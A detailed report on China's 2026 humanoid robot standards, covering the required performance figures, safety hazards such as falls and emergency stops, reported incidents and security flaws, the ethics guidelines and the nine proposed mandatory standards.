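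The target of 200 companies is easier to meet, because China already has more than 140 makers of complete humanoids and many more firms that supply parts. The original wording covers companies that publicise standards and promote their use, so a firm might count for running a training course. A better measure would be the number of robots on sale that have passed the tests.

Several of the draft's tasks continue work already under way, such as grading what humanoids can do and setting rules for their identity codes. Xinhua also links the draft to the June programme, because the draft proposes requirements for how well robots in factories handle objects and cope with their surroundings.

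Yicai reports that the ministry wants standards for open-source hardware and software, open interface protocols, data sharing and the governance of open-source communities. It also wants a system for certifying compatibility. Smaller makers would gain most because they could use shared designs instead of developing everything themselves. A market leader has less to gain, since customers who depend on its software and parts are less likely to leave. Voluntary standards may therefore not be enough to make the largest companies open their systems.

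The draft also encourages Chinese companies and institutes to take part in international standards work, and calls for China and other countries to align their standards and recognise each other's. With full recognition, a maker could test a robot once in China and sell it abroad without repeating the tests. Yicai argues that China should use its large share of production to gain more influence over the rules. Foreign regulators would still have to agree, and they are likely to consider the quality of the tests and the independence of the laboratories before the number of robots China makes.

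An MIIT guideline carries more weight than a plan by TC08 would. Provincial officials take instructions from the ministry, and other committees under it would find the guideline harder to ignore. But the draft came from MIIT alone, although its title includes the word "national", whereas SAC also signed the guides on smart manufacturing and AI standards. If SAC signs the final version for humanoids too, the guideline will have more authority over the national committees whose work overlaps with TC08's. It is unclear whether MIIT has adopted the guideline since the comment period ended.

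## October and November 2026: the first standards with measurable requirements

On 15 October 2026 the market regulator, SAMR, announced that it had approved China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, according to CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). They are recommended standards (GB/T), so compliance is voluntary, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. The national committee for robots led the work, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026), and MIIT's committee did not write the standards. On 16 November MIIT published five sector standards from TC08, which are also voluntary.

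Both sets are more specific than the February framework, which only names categories. The national standards include figures an engineer can test a robot against, such as a minimum rate of successful grasps.

### What the six national standards cover

Five of the six form a series on technical requirements, GB/T 48317. The general part defines common terms and describes a humanoid's body and system architecture. The other four parts cover the abilities a robot needs to carry out a task from start to finish. If the task is to bring a cup of water to a seated person, the part on environmental perception covers finding the cup and the person, and the part on decision and planning covers working out the steps and the route. The part on motion control covers walking and moving the arm steadily, and the part on manipulation covers grasping the cup and handing it over. The sixth standard describes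 a simulation platform for testing these abilities.

Economic Information Daily's *首批人形机器人国家标准发布 越疆参与起草两项标准* (2026) explains that the part on motion control concerns how well the robot carries out an action, and the part on manipulation concerns whether it completes the task. A robot that moved its hand to within a millimetre of the planned position would do well on motion control, but it would fail on manipulation if someone had moved the cup and it grasped nothing.

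The perception part, GB/T 48317.2, should make it easier to compare what different robots can sense, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Its drafters include Unitree, UBTECH, Xiaomi's robotics company and Daimon, which makes camera-based touch sensors and was the only maker of such sensors among them. A tiny camera in the sensor films a soft pad from the inside, and software uses the pad's changing shape to work out where the finger touches an object, how hard it presses and whether the object is slipping. AgiBot's Peng Zhihui had complained that touch sensors lacked a standard approach, but it is unclear whether the perception part specifies one.

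### Projects older than the framework

The February framework had little influence on the national standards, because most of the projects predate it. In April 2025, eight months before TC08 existed, the Beijing municipal government announced that the projects had been approved and listed their subjects as perception, planning, motion control and task execution. By September 2025, SAMR was working on 15 national standards for humanoids, according to GMT8 Press' *The General Administration of Market Supervision is actively promoting the development* (2025). It is less clear when work on the simulation standard began, although MIIT had already called standards on simulation and testing urgent in its 2024 proposal for a committee.

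The projects took about 18 months from approval to publication, which is the normal limit for a recommended standard. Ten of those months had passed when TC08 released its framework. The drafters had probably settled most of the content by then, since they still needed time for public comments, a review meeting and final approval.

Work on TC08's own five standards also began before TC08 existed. All five appear, under slightly different titles, in the draft project list that MIIT published in March 2025, when they belonged to the ministry's AI committee. Work on at least nine of the eleven standards from October and November therefore began before the framework was written.

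Any influence may have run from the national drafts to the framework. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics led the drafting of the motion control part and co-led three others. Unitree helped draft the perception part, and each organisation has a vice-chair on TC08. They had worked on the national drafts for months before the committee released the framework. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the framework's six parts don't match the divisions of the national series. The framework could still place these earlier standards alongside others and show where standards were missing.

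### What the figures require

Most of the published figures come from a Beijing Daily interview with E Lei of the Beijing innovation centre. In Chinese standards, a figure stated with 应 ("shall") is a requirement, and one stated with 宜 ("should") is a recommendation. A company that declares its robot compliant with a standard must meet all the requirements but not necessarily the recommendations.

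The last column of the table follows Beijing Daily's wording.

| Ability | Figure | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the state of the body from the robot's own sensors | At least 200 times a second | Listed among the requirements, no verb |
| Calculating a movement for the whole body | At most 20 ms per cycle | Shall |
| Controlling a joint's motor | At most 1 ms per cycle | Should |
| Top stable walking speed on flat ground, without a load | At least 1 m/s | Listed as a test item, no verb |
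| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% successful | "Must reach" |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects with one arm | At least 85% successful | "Must reach" |
| Moving a heavy object to a set place | At least 15 kg | "Should" in one passage, "must reach" in another |
| Extracting and fusing information | At least 95% accurate | "Requires" |

The 15 kg figure is probably a recommendation. Beijing Daily uses "should" when describing the parts of the standard and "must reach" only in a later, looser summary. If so, a maker of small robots could comply with the manipulation part without building a strong arm. The load is considerable for a humanoid. If the robot holds 15 kg half a metre in front of its shoulders, the weight alone adds about 74 newton-metres of torque there, and the robot has to lean back to keep its balance. The published figure doesn't specify how far or how high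 the robot has to move the object, or whether it may use both arms.

The walking speed is modest compared with racing speeds. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing centre, averaged 11.6 m/s when it won the 100 metres in its class at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds. The walking test is also a poor guide to service work, since the robot carries nothing and the ground is flat. A robot carrying a full cup near a patient would have to walk more slowly, and the recommended top speed close to people is 0.5 m/s. It is unclear how the walking speed figure applies to humanoids on wheels. Dobot, a robot maker that helped draft the motion control and manipulation parts, sells a two-legged model and a wheeled one.

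The 95% figure comes from the part on decision and planning. "Extracting" information presumably means getting facts from the sensors or from a request, for example that there is a cup on the table and that its handle points left. "Fusing" means combining facts from different sources, such as a camera image and a spoken instruction, into a consistent whole. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right about 90% of the time. If it then grasps the cup successfully 90% of the time, it would fetch the cup on about 81% of its errands. The real figure could be higher, because a grasping test may already include some of the errors in perception.

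### How the three control rates fit together

The motion control figures describe three processes that run at different speeds. The robot measures its posture and joint angles 200 times a second, or every 5 ms. Every 20 ms, it calculates how its whole body should move next. Every 1 ms, the controller in each joint compares the joint's position with its target and corrects the motor.

A robot walking at 1 m/s moves 2 cm in 20 ms. During that time, the joint controllers have to work from the previous solution, which is why they run so much faster. They only keep each joint close to its target until the next solution arrives, without accounting for where the robot is going or whether it is about to fall.

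If a nurse bumps into the robot just after it has read its sensors, up to 5 ms pass before the next reading. If that reading just misses the start of a calculation, it waits up to 20 ms for the next one, which may take another 20 ms. The joints then need up to 1 ms to act on the result. In the slowest case the figures allow, the robot would respond with a new whole-body movement after about 46 ms, when it has walked another 4.6 cm. This excludes any delays in the sensors and cables.

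The example also assumes that each calculation fits into one cycle, which the limit on cycle time may not guarantee. E Lei describes the 20 ms and 1 ms figures as limits on the delay between "brain" and joints, but a cycle time is the interval between results. A computer that works on several solutions at once could deliver one every 20 ms even if each took 60 ms, and the robot would always act on old information. To rule this out, a standard has to limit the time from a sensor reading to the resulting movement.

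These rates are close to what engineers already use. The two controllers in *RAPID*, for example, take exactly 20 ms and 1 ms per cycle.

E Lei says a humanoid with fewer than 200 updates a second basically cannot move, or moves awkwardly and can't do any work. This is plausible for a robot that has to balance on two legs. A robot on a stable wheeled base could probably manage with fewer, so the claim is too general if the standard covers such robots.

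### Why 90% is a low minimum for grasping

Most jobs consist of many grasps. If the attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds at 90% of grasps has about a 35% chance of completing ten in a row (0.9 to the power of 10). At 85%, the rate for soft or fragile objects, the chance is about 20%. At 99%, it is about 90%. The sample factory task in the June planning form specifies a 99% success rate.

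A second attempt can close much of this gap. If the robot notices a failed grasp and tries again with the same 90% chance of success, both attempts fail only 1% of the time. Retrying works for a mug that stays on the table but not for a glass that the robot has already dropped. The lower minimum for fragile objects therefore applies where failure does the most harm.

Failures are also rarely independent. A robot may grasp every mug but miss nearly all transparent glasses because its depth camera can't see them. It would score about 90% in a test with nine mugs and one glass, but in a café that uses only glasses it would fail almost every time, even on a second attempt. A buyer needs to know which objects the testers used as well as the score.

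E Lei calls the figures a floor, not a ceiling. The 90% rate fits this description because it can exclude clearly unready robots but can't show that a robot is good enough for a particular job. Its main benefit may be a common way of counting. E Lei gives the example of parcel sorting, where companies advertise how many items their robots sort per hour but calculate the number differently, so a warehouse can't compare them. MIIT counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in July, according to Xinhua. Few buyers could test many of them.

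### Test methods come after the requirements

A success rate means little without a fixed test, because the number of attempts can matter as much as the required percentage. If a test allows ten attempts and requires at least nine successes, a robot with a true success rate of 80% would pass about 38% of the time. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 90, the same robot would pass less than 1% of the time.

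Work on a national series of test methods began in Wuhan on 13 August 2026, two months before the requirements came out. *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* (Securities Times, 2026) describes a series of seven standards and names four subjects: general matters, perception, planning and motion control. These match parts of the requirements. More than 200 people attended the opening meeting, including staff from companies such as Unitree, Xiaomi's robotics company, ZTE and Galbot, and from universities including the University of Bamberg in Germany.

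If the new series takes the usual 18 months from that meeting, it will be ready around February 2028, ten months after the requirements take effect. Until then, a maker could use its own test to declare that its robot reaches 90%, unless the requirements specify details such as the objects and the number of attempts. A buyer can reduce this problem by writing the test into the contract.

The simulation standard fills part of the gap. It sets a common platform architecture and test methods, and Beijing Daily compares it to an examination hall in which every robot faces the same scenes under the same rules. A tester can repeat a simulated task exactly, which is almost impossible with a real cup on a real table. But the results depend on how well the simulation matches reality. Somebody has to supply a digital model of the robot with its weight, friction and motor strength, and a maker would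 benefit from a model that makes its robot look better than it is. Soft objects are especially hard to simulate because the software has to calculate how they bend and slip. A good test would therefore repeat some of the simulated tasks on the real robot and compare the scores.

The benchmark standard that CAICT led, in force since June, covers both simulated and real tests and could help with this. An international method for testing walking may also be available soon. Part 5 of ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots*, which is in the approval stage, covers the locomotion of legged robots, including two-legged ones. It describes how to measure performance but doesn't specify which kind of performance to test for a given robot.

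### TC08's five sector standards

The five standards from TC08 cover robot grading, two kinds of components, and training. They took effect on the day of publication. They took about 20 months instead of the planned 12, as did the standard on data generation in the same announcement.

| Standard | Subject | Main drafters planned in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SJ/T 12353—2026 | Training grounds | Shanghai innovation centre, Leju, Fourier |
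| SJ/T 12354—2026 | Training data | Shanghai innovation centre, Leju, Fourier |
| SJ/T 12355—2026 | Grading of intelligence | Chinese Institute of Electronics, Beijing and Shanghai innovation centres |
| SJ/T 12356—2026 | Integrated electric joints | Beijing innovation centre, UBTECH, Xiaomi's robotics company |
| SJ/T 12357—2026 | Dexterous hands | Shanghai AI research institute, China Academy of Industrial Internet, Inspire Robots |

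The grading standard has six levels, from L0 to L5. It judges a robot on four dimensions: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, action performance, and cooperation and interaction, according to *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准*. It is meant to let buyers compare robots without relying on vague claims such as "highly intelligent". A low level isn't a failure, unlike falling short of the minimum values in the national standards. A factory may be content with a cheap L2 robot that moves boxes along a fixed route.

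The published summaries do not make clear how a robot's scores on the four dimensions are combined into one level. A robot that reaches level 4 in perception and in carrying out actions, level 3 in decision-making and only level 1 in interaction would be L1 if the lowest score counts, but L3 if the scores are averaged. Using the lowest score is safer for a hospital, where poor interaction with patients is a serious weakness, while averaging would suit a warehouse where the robot hardly meets anyone. Publishing all four scores would serve both, although companies will probably prefer to advertise a single number.

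Gasgoo reports that a national guidance document on classifying the intelligence of embodied AI had reached the approval stage by October, so there may soon be a second scale. SC42 had cancelled a grading project by the spring and seemed to be leaving the subject to TC08. Either the subject has come back under another project or a parallel one survived. SC42's working group also used levels L0 to L5 in its December 2025 plans, so buyers could see two "L3" ratings with different meanings. MIIT asked for common grading methods in its August draft guideline, and reconciling the two scales would be an obvious first step.

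The training data standard is also related to two national standards that were open for comment by October. One covers data sets of whole-body humanoid movements, and the other covers general requirements for operating robots by remote control. People often operate robots remotely to record training data, so the three documents need to agree on matters such as how to label a movement. Otherwise, a company that collected data under one standard might have to convert it for another.

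### Joints, hands and a much older component

The joint standard deals mainly with the large joints in the torso and legs. Its test methods should let robot makers compare joints from different suppliers. Suppliers often advertise a joint's highest torque, but some joints can sustain it for only a few seconds before the motor overheats. A common test could require suppliers to report the torque a joint can sustain for a fixed time at a fixed temperature. The published summary contains no limits for torque, weight or accuracy, so it is unclear whether the standard sets minimum values or only specifies how to measure these properties.

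The hand standard also covers delivery, which may reduce disputes over products that don't match their descriptions. It is meant for hands used in factories, homes, medical assistance, education and research. A factory hand must survive millions of cycles, while one that helps patients has to be gentle and easy to clean. Hands for all these uses can share interfaces, but it would make little sense to set the same minimum strength for them.

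Many robot joints contain a harmonic reducer, a compact gear that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The motor turns an oval part inside a thin, flexible gear, which presses the gear's teeth against a rigid ring at two opposite points. If the flexible gear has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the motor shifts the flexible gear by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn. Apart from friction losses, the joint then has 100 times the motor's torque. The teeth have almost no play between them, which matters in an arm because a small error at the shoulder becomes a large one at the hand.

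China revised both national standards for these reducers in 2026, the first major update in more than 30 years, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). GB/T 12601-2026 defines the terms, and GB/T 14118-2026 sets product categories, quality requirements and test procedures. Both take effect on 1 April 2027, the same day as the humanoid standards, and also apply to industrial robots.

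The revision probably matters more to component makers than most of the new humanoid standards do, since harmonic reducers are a mature product that customers already buy in large numbers. Suppliers shipped 1.4 million of them for robots in China in 2025, and Global Times quoted a forecast of 20.7 million for 2030. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems and other foreign suppliers long led the high end of the market. A Chinese maker that wants to replace them has to convince customers of its quality, and results from a common test are more convincing than its own claims.

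### Did the standards come too early?

The part on decision and planning follows no international standard because, according to its public explanation, none of this kind existed abroad. Beijing Daily asked E Lei why China was writing standards so early, when nobody in the world had settled how humanoids should work. The worry is that if buyers and officials ask for robots that comply, companies will build what the standard describes, and a better design that doesn't fit the standard well will struggle to find customers.

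E Lei agreed that the work had started early. Traditional industries usually begin mass production before adding standards, but the authorities wanted leading companies and research institutes to give this new industry provisional guidance. The standards would give companies a direction that wouldn't turn out to be wrong, without limiting the variety of technical approaches. The figures were only minimums, which the drafters had set through repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users.

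The reply is convincing for some of the requirements. A minimum success rate for grasping leaves the maker free to use two fingers or five, touch sensors or none, and any kind of AI. Walking speed is also a requirement about results, and it leaves the maker similarly free. If either minimum turns out to be too low, it will be useless but do little other harm.

The requirements are less convincing where a figure assumes a particular design. To check whether a robot "fuses information" with 95% accuracy, a tester needs to see the fused information. A robot with a separate planner may produce a list of objects and positions that the tester can compare with the room, but a vision-language-action model may have no such list. Its maker could add an output just for the test, but that output might not reflect what the model uses to act. It is similarly unclear how the limit on whole-body calculations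 applies to models that issue a second's worth of movements at once. If the industry moves to single models for planning and movement, as Galbot's founder advocates, the part on decision and planning will probably be the first to need revision.

E Lei's promise of neutrality also conflicts somewhat with what others hope standards will do. Wei Kai of CAICT told Economic Information Daily that the benchmark standard for embodied AI could help the industry identify valuable technical approaches early and waste less on others. That would be useful if the benchmark measures the right things, but otherwise it would steer money away from good ideas. The companies that helped with the drafting are also unlikely to have proposed minimum values that their own robots could not reach, so these minimums are riskier for newcomers with unusual designs.

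The committee for robots issued full recommended standards rather than guidance documents (GB/Z), the softer form that SC42 has used for much of its work on embodied AI. Buyers and officials are more likely to treat full recommended standards as a benchmark.

Much therefore depends on how quickly the standards are revised. Zhu Jie of AgiBot wants practical trials and continual revision, and says the company will use its tests in factories, homes and shops to improve the standards. Committees normally review a national standard within five years, which here means by late 2031. E Lei expects humanoids to take off in some applications between 2028 and 2030, so a review in late 2031 would come after the period when the technology may change most. The reducer standards are a discouraging precedent, having gone more than three decades without a major update. But gears change far more slowly than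 a robot's AI, and with about 400 models on the market, there will be more pressure to keep the humanoid standards current.

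## Safety around people and the mandatory standards proposed in December 2026

Most of the published figures in the October standards measure whether a humanoid can do its job. Only one, a recommended top speed near people, is about protecting them. On 2 December 2026, MIIT proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, on subjects from electrical safety to ethics. These proposals are applications to start work on the standards, so no company has to comply with the standards yet.

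### How a humanoid can cause harm

Most industrial robot arms work behind a fence or slow down when someone comes close. Humanoids are meant to share spaces such as hospital wards and kitchens with people, so their makers can't rely on distance to keep people safe.

The most obvious hazard is a collision. A robot carrying water down a hospital corridor may walk into a patient who steps out of a doorway, or hit a nurse with its elbow as it turns. Pinching can injure someone even when the robot moves slowly. A child's finger can get caught behind a bending knee or between the robot's hand and a cup it is holding, and a motor that helps carry the robot's weight is strong enough to break the finger. Unlike a robot arm bolted to the ground, a two-legged robot can also fall on someone after a push, a fault or a step onto a wet floor.

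The battery can also catch fire. If a fall, a defect or an unsuitable charger damages a lithium-ion cell, the cell can heat up until it ignites and sets fire to the cells beside it. The smoke is toxic, which is especially dangerous on a hospital ward where patients can't leave their beds.

Software and data create other dangers. Someone who hacks a humanoid can move its arms as well as steal its files. The cameras the robot uses to find objects also film patients, visitors and the inside of people's homes.

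Emotional dependence is harder to define. A robot that remembers a lonely patient's family and seems pleased to see the patient can be a comfort, but it can also lead the patient to withdraw from other people or trust its advice too much. A company that charges by the hour has a reason to encourage that dependence.

### Incidents and security flaws so far

There seem to be no public accident statistics for Chinese humanoids, and TC08 has not yet built its planned accident database, so most of the evidence is video. In February 2025, a Unitree humanoid performing at a festival lurched towards spectators, and staff pulled it back. In a video from that May, another Unitree robot, hanging from a stand, suddenly thrashed its arms and legs and knocked over equipment while two people backed away. Neither video shows a serious injury. They show that such robots can move violently without warning,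 but not how often this happens.

The evidence on security is more systematic. In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. The affected robots shared the same encryption keys, so an attacker who knew the keys could take full control of any of them within radio range. That robot could then infect others nearby. The flaw affected both humanoid and four-legged models. Other researchers found that a Unitree humanoid regularly sent data about its condition to servers in China without telling the user. Unitree said soon after the Bluetooth disclosure that it had completed most of the fixes.

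All these cases involve Unitree, which sells comparatively cheap robots to many laboratories, so outsiders have had more chances to film and examine them. Rivals' robots may have fewer known flaws only because fewer people have examined them, so these cases do not show that Unitree's are the most dangerous.

### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

On many machines, the emergency stop cuts power to the motors. This usually makes a conveyor belt safe because the belt stops moving. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, and without power its knees buckle unless brakes lock them.

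If the robot's centre of mass, the point at which its weight balances, fell freely by 0.8 m, the fall would take 0.4 seconds. If the robot instead toppled like a stiff 1.6 m pole already leaning by five degrees, it would take about 1.2 seconds. A patient in a wheelchair can't get out of the way in either case. A nurse who presses the button because the robot's arm is about to hit a patient may therefore bring the whole robot down on that patient.

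Engineers have several ways to reduce this risk, all of them with drawbacks:

- Brakes can lock the joints when the power goes. This works if the robot's weight is above its feet, but a robot in the middle of a step will topple over stiffly.
- The robot can finish its step, crouch or kneel, and only then cut the power. This takes longer and relies on the same sensors, software and motors that may have caused the emergency.
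- The robot can freeze while its motors stay on. This is useful when someone has come too close, but not when the battery is on fire or an intruder controls the software.
- A wheeled base avoids most of the problem, although a tall robot on wheels can still tip over if it brakes hard or reaches too far.

Hands need a different kind of stop, because a brake would keep a robot's fingers closed if they had gripped a patient's hand. Even without a brake, the fingers can be very hard to push open if their gears multiply the motor's force a hundredfold. A good emergency stop may have to open the hand and hold the arms still while the legs lower the robot to the floor.

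Participants in the June deployment programme were asked to improve emergency braking, and ISO is developing a separate standard for robots that have to balance. A useful test would be to press the emergency stop button at random moments while the robot walks, turns and carries a load, then measure how long it takes to come to rest and how far from its path any part of it lands. The published summaries of the October standards mention no such test.

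### The recommended speed of 0.5 m/s

None of the six October standards is mainly about safety, though CCTV presented them partly as a way to ensure it. According to RFID World's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), they also provide a basis for assessing whether people can interact safely with robots.

The only published safety figure is 0.5 m/s, about half an adult's strolling speed. Beijing Daily describes it first as the recommended top speed for robots near people, and then as a safety "red line" written into the national standard. "Red line" suggests a binding limit, but the figure is a recommendation in a voluntary standard. A maker could probably declare that its robot complies and still let it walk faster beside a patient. The figure would bind the maker if a hospital wrote it into the purchase contract, or if one of the future mandatory standards included it.

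It is unclear how close a person has to be for the recommendation to apply. The distance matters because a robot needs time to react. If it takes half a second to detect someone and stop, it travels 25 cm at 0.5 m/s and 50 cm at 1 m/s. If a nurse is also walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the gap closes at 1.5 m/s even when the robot follows the recommendation.

A speed limit near people also works only if the robot detects them, including when they are sitting, lying down or partly hidden. The October standards include a test that requires a humanoid to walk at 1 m/s or more, so a compliant robot can go at least twice as fast as the speed recommended near people. If its cameras miss a person behind a curtain, it may not slow down.

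Beijing Daily presents the figure as a walking speed, so it may not apply to the arms. A forearm and hand that together weigh 4 kg have 18 joules of kinetic energy when they swing at 3 m/s, which is more than a 60 kg robot has when it walks at the recommended speed.

### What a speed limit can and can't do

The energy of a moving robot is half its mass times the square of its speed. The energy that a fall releases is the robot's mass times the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s², times the height through which its centre of mass drops. For an assumed robot of 60 kg, this gives:

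| Situation | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at 0.5 m/s | ½ × 60 × 0.5² | 7.5 joules |
| Walking at 1 m/s | ½ × 60 × 1² | 30 joules |
| Centre of mass drops 0.8 m | 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 | About 470 joules |

Halving the walking speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Suppose the robot walks into someone whose back is against a wall, and a soft cover on its chest gives way by 2 cm. The average force is the energy divided by that distance, or 375 newtons at 0.5 m/s and 1,500 newtons at 1 m/s. With a hard cover that gives way by only 0.5 cm, the force would be 1,500 newtons even at the lower speed. A speed limit is therefore good protection in a collision, but padding can matter just as much.

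The advised speed limit reduces the energy of a fall by less than 5%. The fall itself releases over 60 times as much energy as the robot has when it walks at 0.5 m/s. With the walking energy included, the total is about 480 joules at that speed and 500 joules at the higher one. A slower robot may fall less often, however, if it has more time to recover from a stumble.

These figures do not translate directly into injuries, because much of the energy of a fall may go into the floor, and a blow that only bruises a thigh can fracture a skull. But they indicate which measures would help. A 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops half a metre releases about 150 joules, less than a third as much as the 60 kg robot. If the 60 kg robot lowers its centre of mass by 0.3 m under control before it loses its balance, about 290 joules remain. A robot 1.6 m tall can hit anything within about 1.6 m of its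 feet, which is most of the space around a hospital bed. Limits on weight and height, a controlled crouch and a rule about how close people may stand would all reduce the danger from falls more than a lower walking speed would.

### The science ministry's ethics guidelines

On 30 November, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots, a wider group than humanoids. They start from general principles such as human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes three more specific demands.

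Robots should carry prominent markers that identify them as robots, and must not hide that they are not human or imitate a person in a way that could mislead people. These rules matter more for robots with realistic faces than for today's metal and plastic humanoids, which few people would mistake for a person at close range. UBTECH presented lifelike models this year that can display more than 20 emotional states, according to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news digest.

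Developers should also let people intervene and take control to suspend, adjust or end what a robot is doing. The ability to adjust is important for humanoids because an operator can steer the robot away from a patient and make it sit down, which is better than only being able to switch it off.

The third demand is that developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance, emotional manipulation and "improper inducement". Xinhua gives no examples of the last term, but it could include a robot persuading a confused patient to buy something.

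Xinhua's summary mentions no penalties, tests or measurable limits. The guidelines will probably have the most effect on projects that someone, such as a university ethics board or research funder, already reviews before they start. A company that pays for its own development has less reason to follow them.

### The nine proposed mandatory standards

MIIT had already called for standards on ethics and for assessments of humanoids' social impact in its August draft guideline, Xinhua reported. TC08's February initiative on safe development was only an appeal to the industry. The notice of 2 December goes further by proposing mandatory standards.

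In the notice, MIIT's science and technology department announces nine projects for mandatory national standards and asks anyone who disagrees to email a feedback form between 3 and 9 December. The main text names only the electrical safety project, and an annex lists all nine. Xinhua also gives the titles of the mechanical safety and ethical design projects. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) describes the subjects of the other six in English, without their official titles. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from these subjects.

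| Proposed standard | What it would probably deal with |
|---|---|
| Electrical safety requirements | Electric shock, overheating, battery fires |
| Mechanical safety requirements | Collisions, pinching, perhaps falls |
| Ethical design requirements | Emotional dependence, deception, privacy |
| Chargers | Shock and fire during charging |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Radio interference from or with the robot |
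| Cryptography | Hacking, protection of stored and transmitted data |
| Sensitive personal data | Privacy |
| Data recording | Evidence after an accident |
| Whole-machine management | Possibly identity codes, repairs and disposal |

The nine subjects of the proposed standards together cover nearly all the hazards of a humanoid in a hospital. Electromagnetic compatibility matters there because the motors of a robot beside a bed could disturb a heart monitor, and a strong radio signal could disturb the robot's own sensors. The clearest gap is falls. None of the nine is specifically about balance or emergency stops, so the drafters will decide whether the mechanical standard deals with them. If they adapt the rules for robot arms, they could easily leave out falls, the hazard that releases the most energy.

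The cryptography project is also relevant to the argument about the committee's military purpose. Cheung's prediction that Chinese humanoids would have to use domestic encryption now looks more plausible, because a mandatory standard could impose such a rule, unlike TC08's voluntary ones. But the project's subject doesn't show which encryption methods the standard will require, and the Unitree flaw is a good civilian reason to have a cryptography standard. Requiring a separate key for each robot would have made that flaw much harder to exploit, whichever country's encryption methods the maker used.

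UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are among the organisations that will help draft the standards, according to Stan. They know best how their robots fail. They would also have to pay for any redesign, and a large maker can afford tests that might be too expensive for a start-up. Hospitals, care homes and insurers, by contrast, have an interest in strict limits, but Stan mentions none of them among the drafters.

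### Why these are not yet rules

The current consultation is about whether to start the projects. Critics can object to a subject or its proposed scope, but the main debate about wording and limits comes later. Much of the news coverage makes the proposals sound more advanced than they are. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026), for example, refers to "draft rules" and dates their release to 2 November, a month too early.

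Each project must still go through the full procedure for a mandatory national standard, from SAC's approval of the project to final approval of the text. Officials can change or drop a requirement at any stage.

AiSeek reports that each of the nine standards has a development period of 18 months. The normal limit for a mandatory standard is 24 months. If SAC approved the projects early in 2027, the standards would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. They could also run late, as TC08's five sector standards took eight months longer than planned. Until the new standards are ready, a maker can legally sell a humanoid that meets none of the planned requirements, as long as it complies with existing laws on matters such as product quality and personal data.

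The seven-day comment period is short even for this early stage, when SAC normally allows at least 30 days. A robot maker on the drafting team can respond within a week, but a patients' association that first has to work out what the proposal means may need longer.

The ethics project could also face a legal objection. The Standardization Law allows mandatory standards only for certain purposes, and while electrical safety clearly qualifies, protecting human dignity is not among them. Stan reports that the ministry regards "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" as a threat to human dignity. MIIT can still argue that emotional dependence harms health, or rely on the law's broad category of social management. That category is vague enough that the objection probably won't stop the project, although it might narrow the standard to harms backed by evidence.

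### The planned ethics clauses and how to test them

The ministry says the ethics standard is needed because humanoids with large AI models are moving into home care, elderly care, childcare and public services, where they talk to and touch people, and no common binding rules apply. According to Xinhua, the standard would set minimum requirements for ethical design throughout a robot's life, including algorithms and social fairness. Its most specific clauses concern data and interaction.

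A mandatory standard needs requirements that two laboratories would judge the same way, since a failed test can keep a product off the market. The planned clauses vary greatly in how consistently laboratories could judge them. No official test methods have been published, so the tests in the table are suggestions.

| Planned clause | Possible test | What the drafters must define |
|---|---|---|
| Constant disclosure that it is a robot | Check the label, light or message whenever the robot is on | The form of the disclosure |
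| User confirms intimate contact first | Try to trigger such contact without confirmation | "Intimate", and who can consent |
| One-key switch for emotional mode | Compare behaviour before and after | What has to change |
| Limits on emotional companionship | Measure hours of use or types of conversation | "Excessive" |
| Ban on inducing emotional dependence | Scripted conversations, long-term studies of users | "Inducing" and "dependence" |
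| Automatic protection in private settings | Take the robot into a bathroom and check what it records | Which settings count |
| Encrypted storage of biometric data | Try to read faces or voices from its memory | The strength of the encryption |
| Deletion of data within time limits | Search for the data after the limit | The limits, and whether servers count |
| Irreversible destruction of data at disposal | Try to recover the data | How hard the tester must try |
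| Unique, tamper-proof identity code | Try to change the code | How hard the tester must try |

The data clauses and the identity code are the easiest to test. Security laboratories already try to read and alter protected information in other devices. The main task is to decide how much time and equipment the tester gets, since nothing is tamper-proof against unlimited effort. The code would build on TC08's identity scheme, and the Beijing Municipal Government also expects special "ID cards" to follow from that scheme.

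Disclosure is easy to test once the drafters decide what form it must take. A label on the chest would meet a requirement for "constant" disclosure, but a blind patient couldn't read it. A spoken reminder every few minutes would reach that patient but would irritate other people on the ward. The science ministry asks only for a visible marker in its guidelines, so a robot could follow them and still fail the standard if MIIT requires an active message.

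The clause on intimate contact is clear in simple cases, such as a robot that offers a hug, but harder to apply in care work. A robot that washes a patient has to touch intimate parts of the body, and asking before every movement would make the job impossible. Someone with advanced dementia may press "yes" without understanding the question. In an emergency, waiting for an answer could cause harm, such as when a patient is about to fall and the robot could catch them. The standard will need to specify how long a confirmation lasts, when a relative or nurse can give it and which emergencies are exempt.

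A laboratory can easily check whether one press turns off the emotional mode. Specifying what "off" means is harder. A single setting may disable a smiling face or an affectionate voice, but many robots will use a large language model for conversation, and its warmth is part of how it answers, not a separate program. The robot might stop smiling and still tell the patient that it missed her. One solution would be to list forbidden behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or asking the user to stay, and count how often they occur in several hundred scripted conversations after someone presses the switch.

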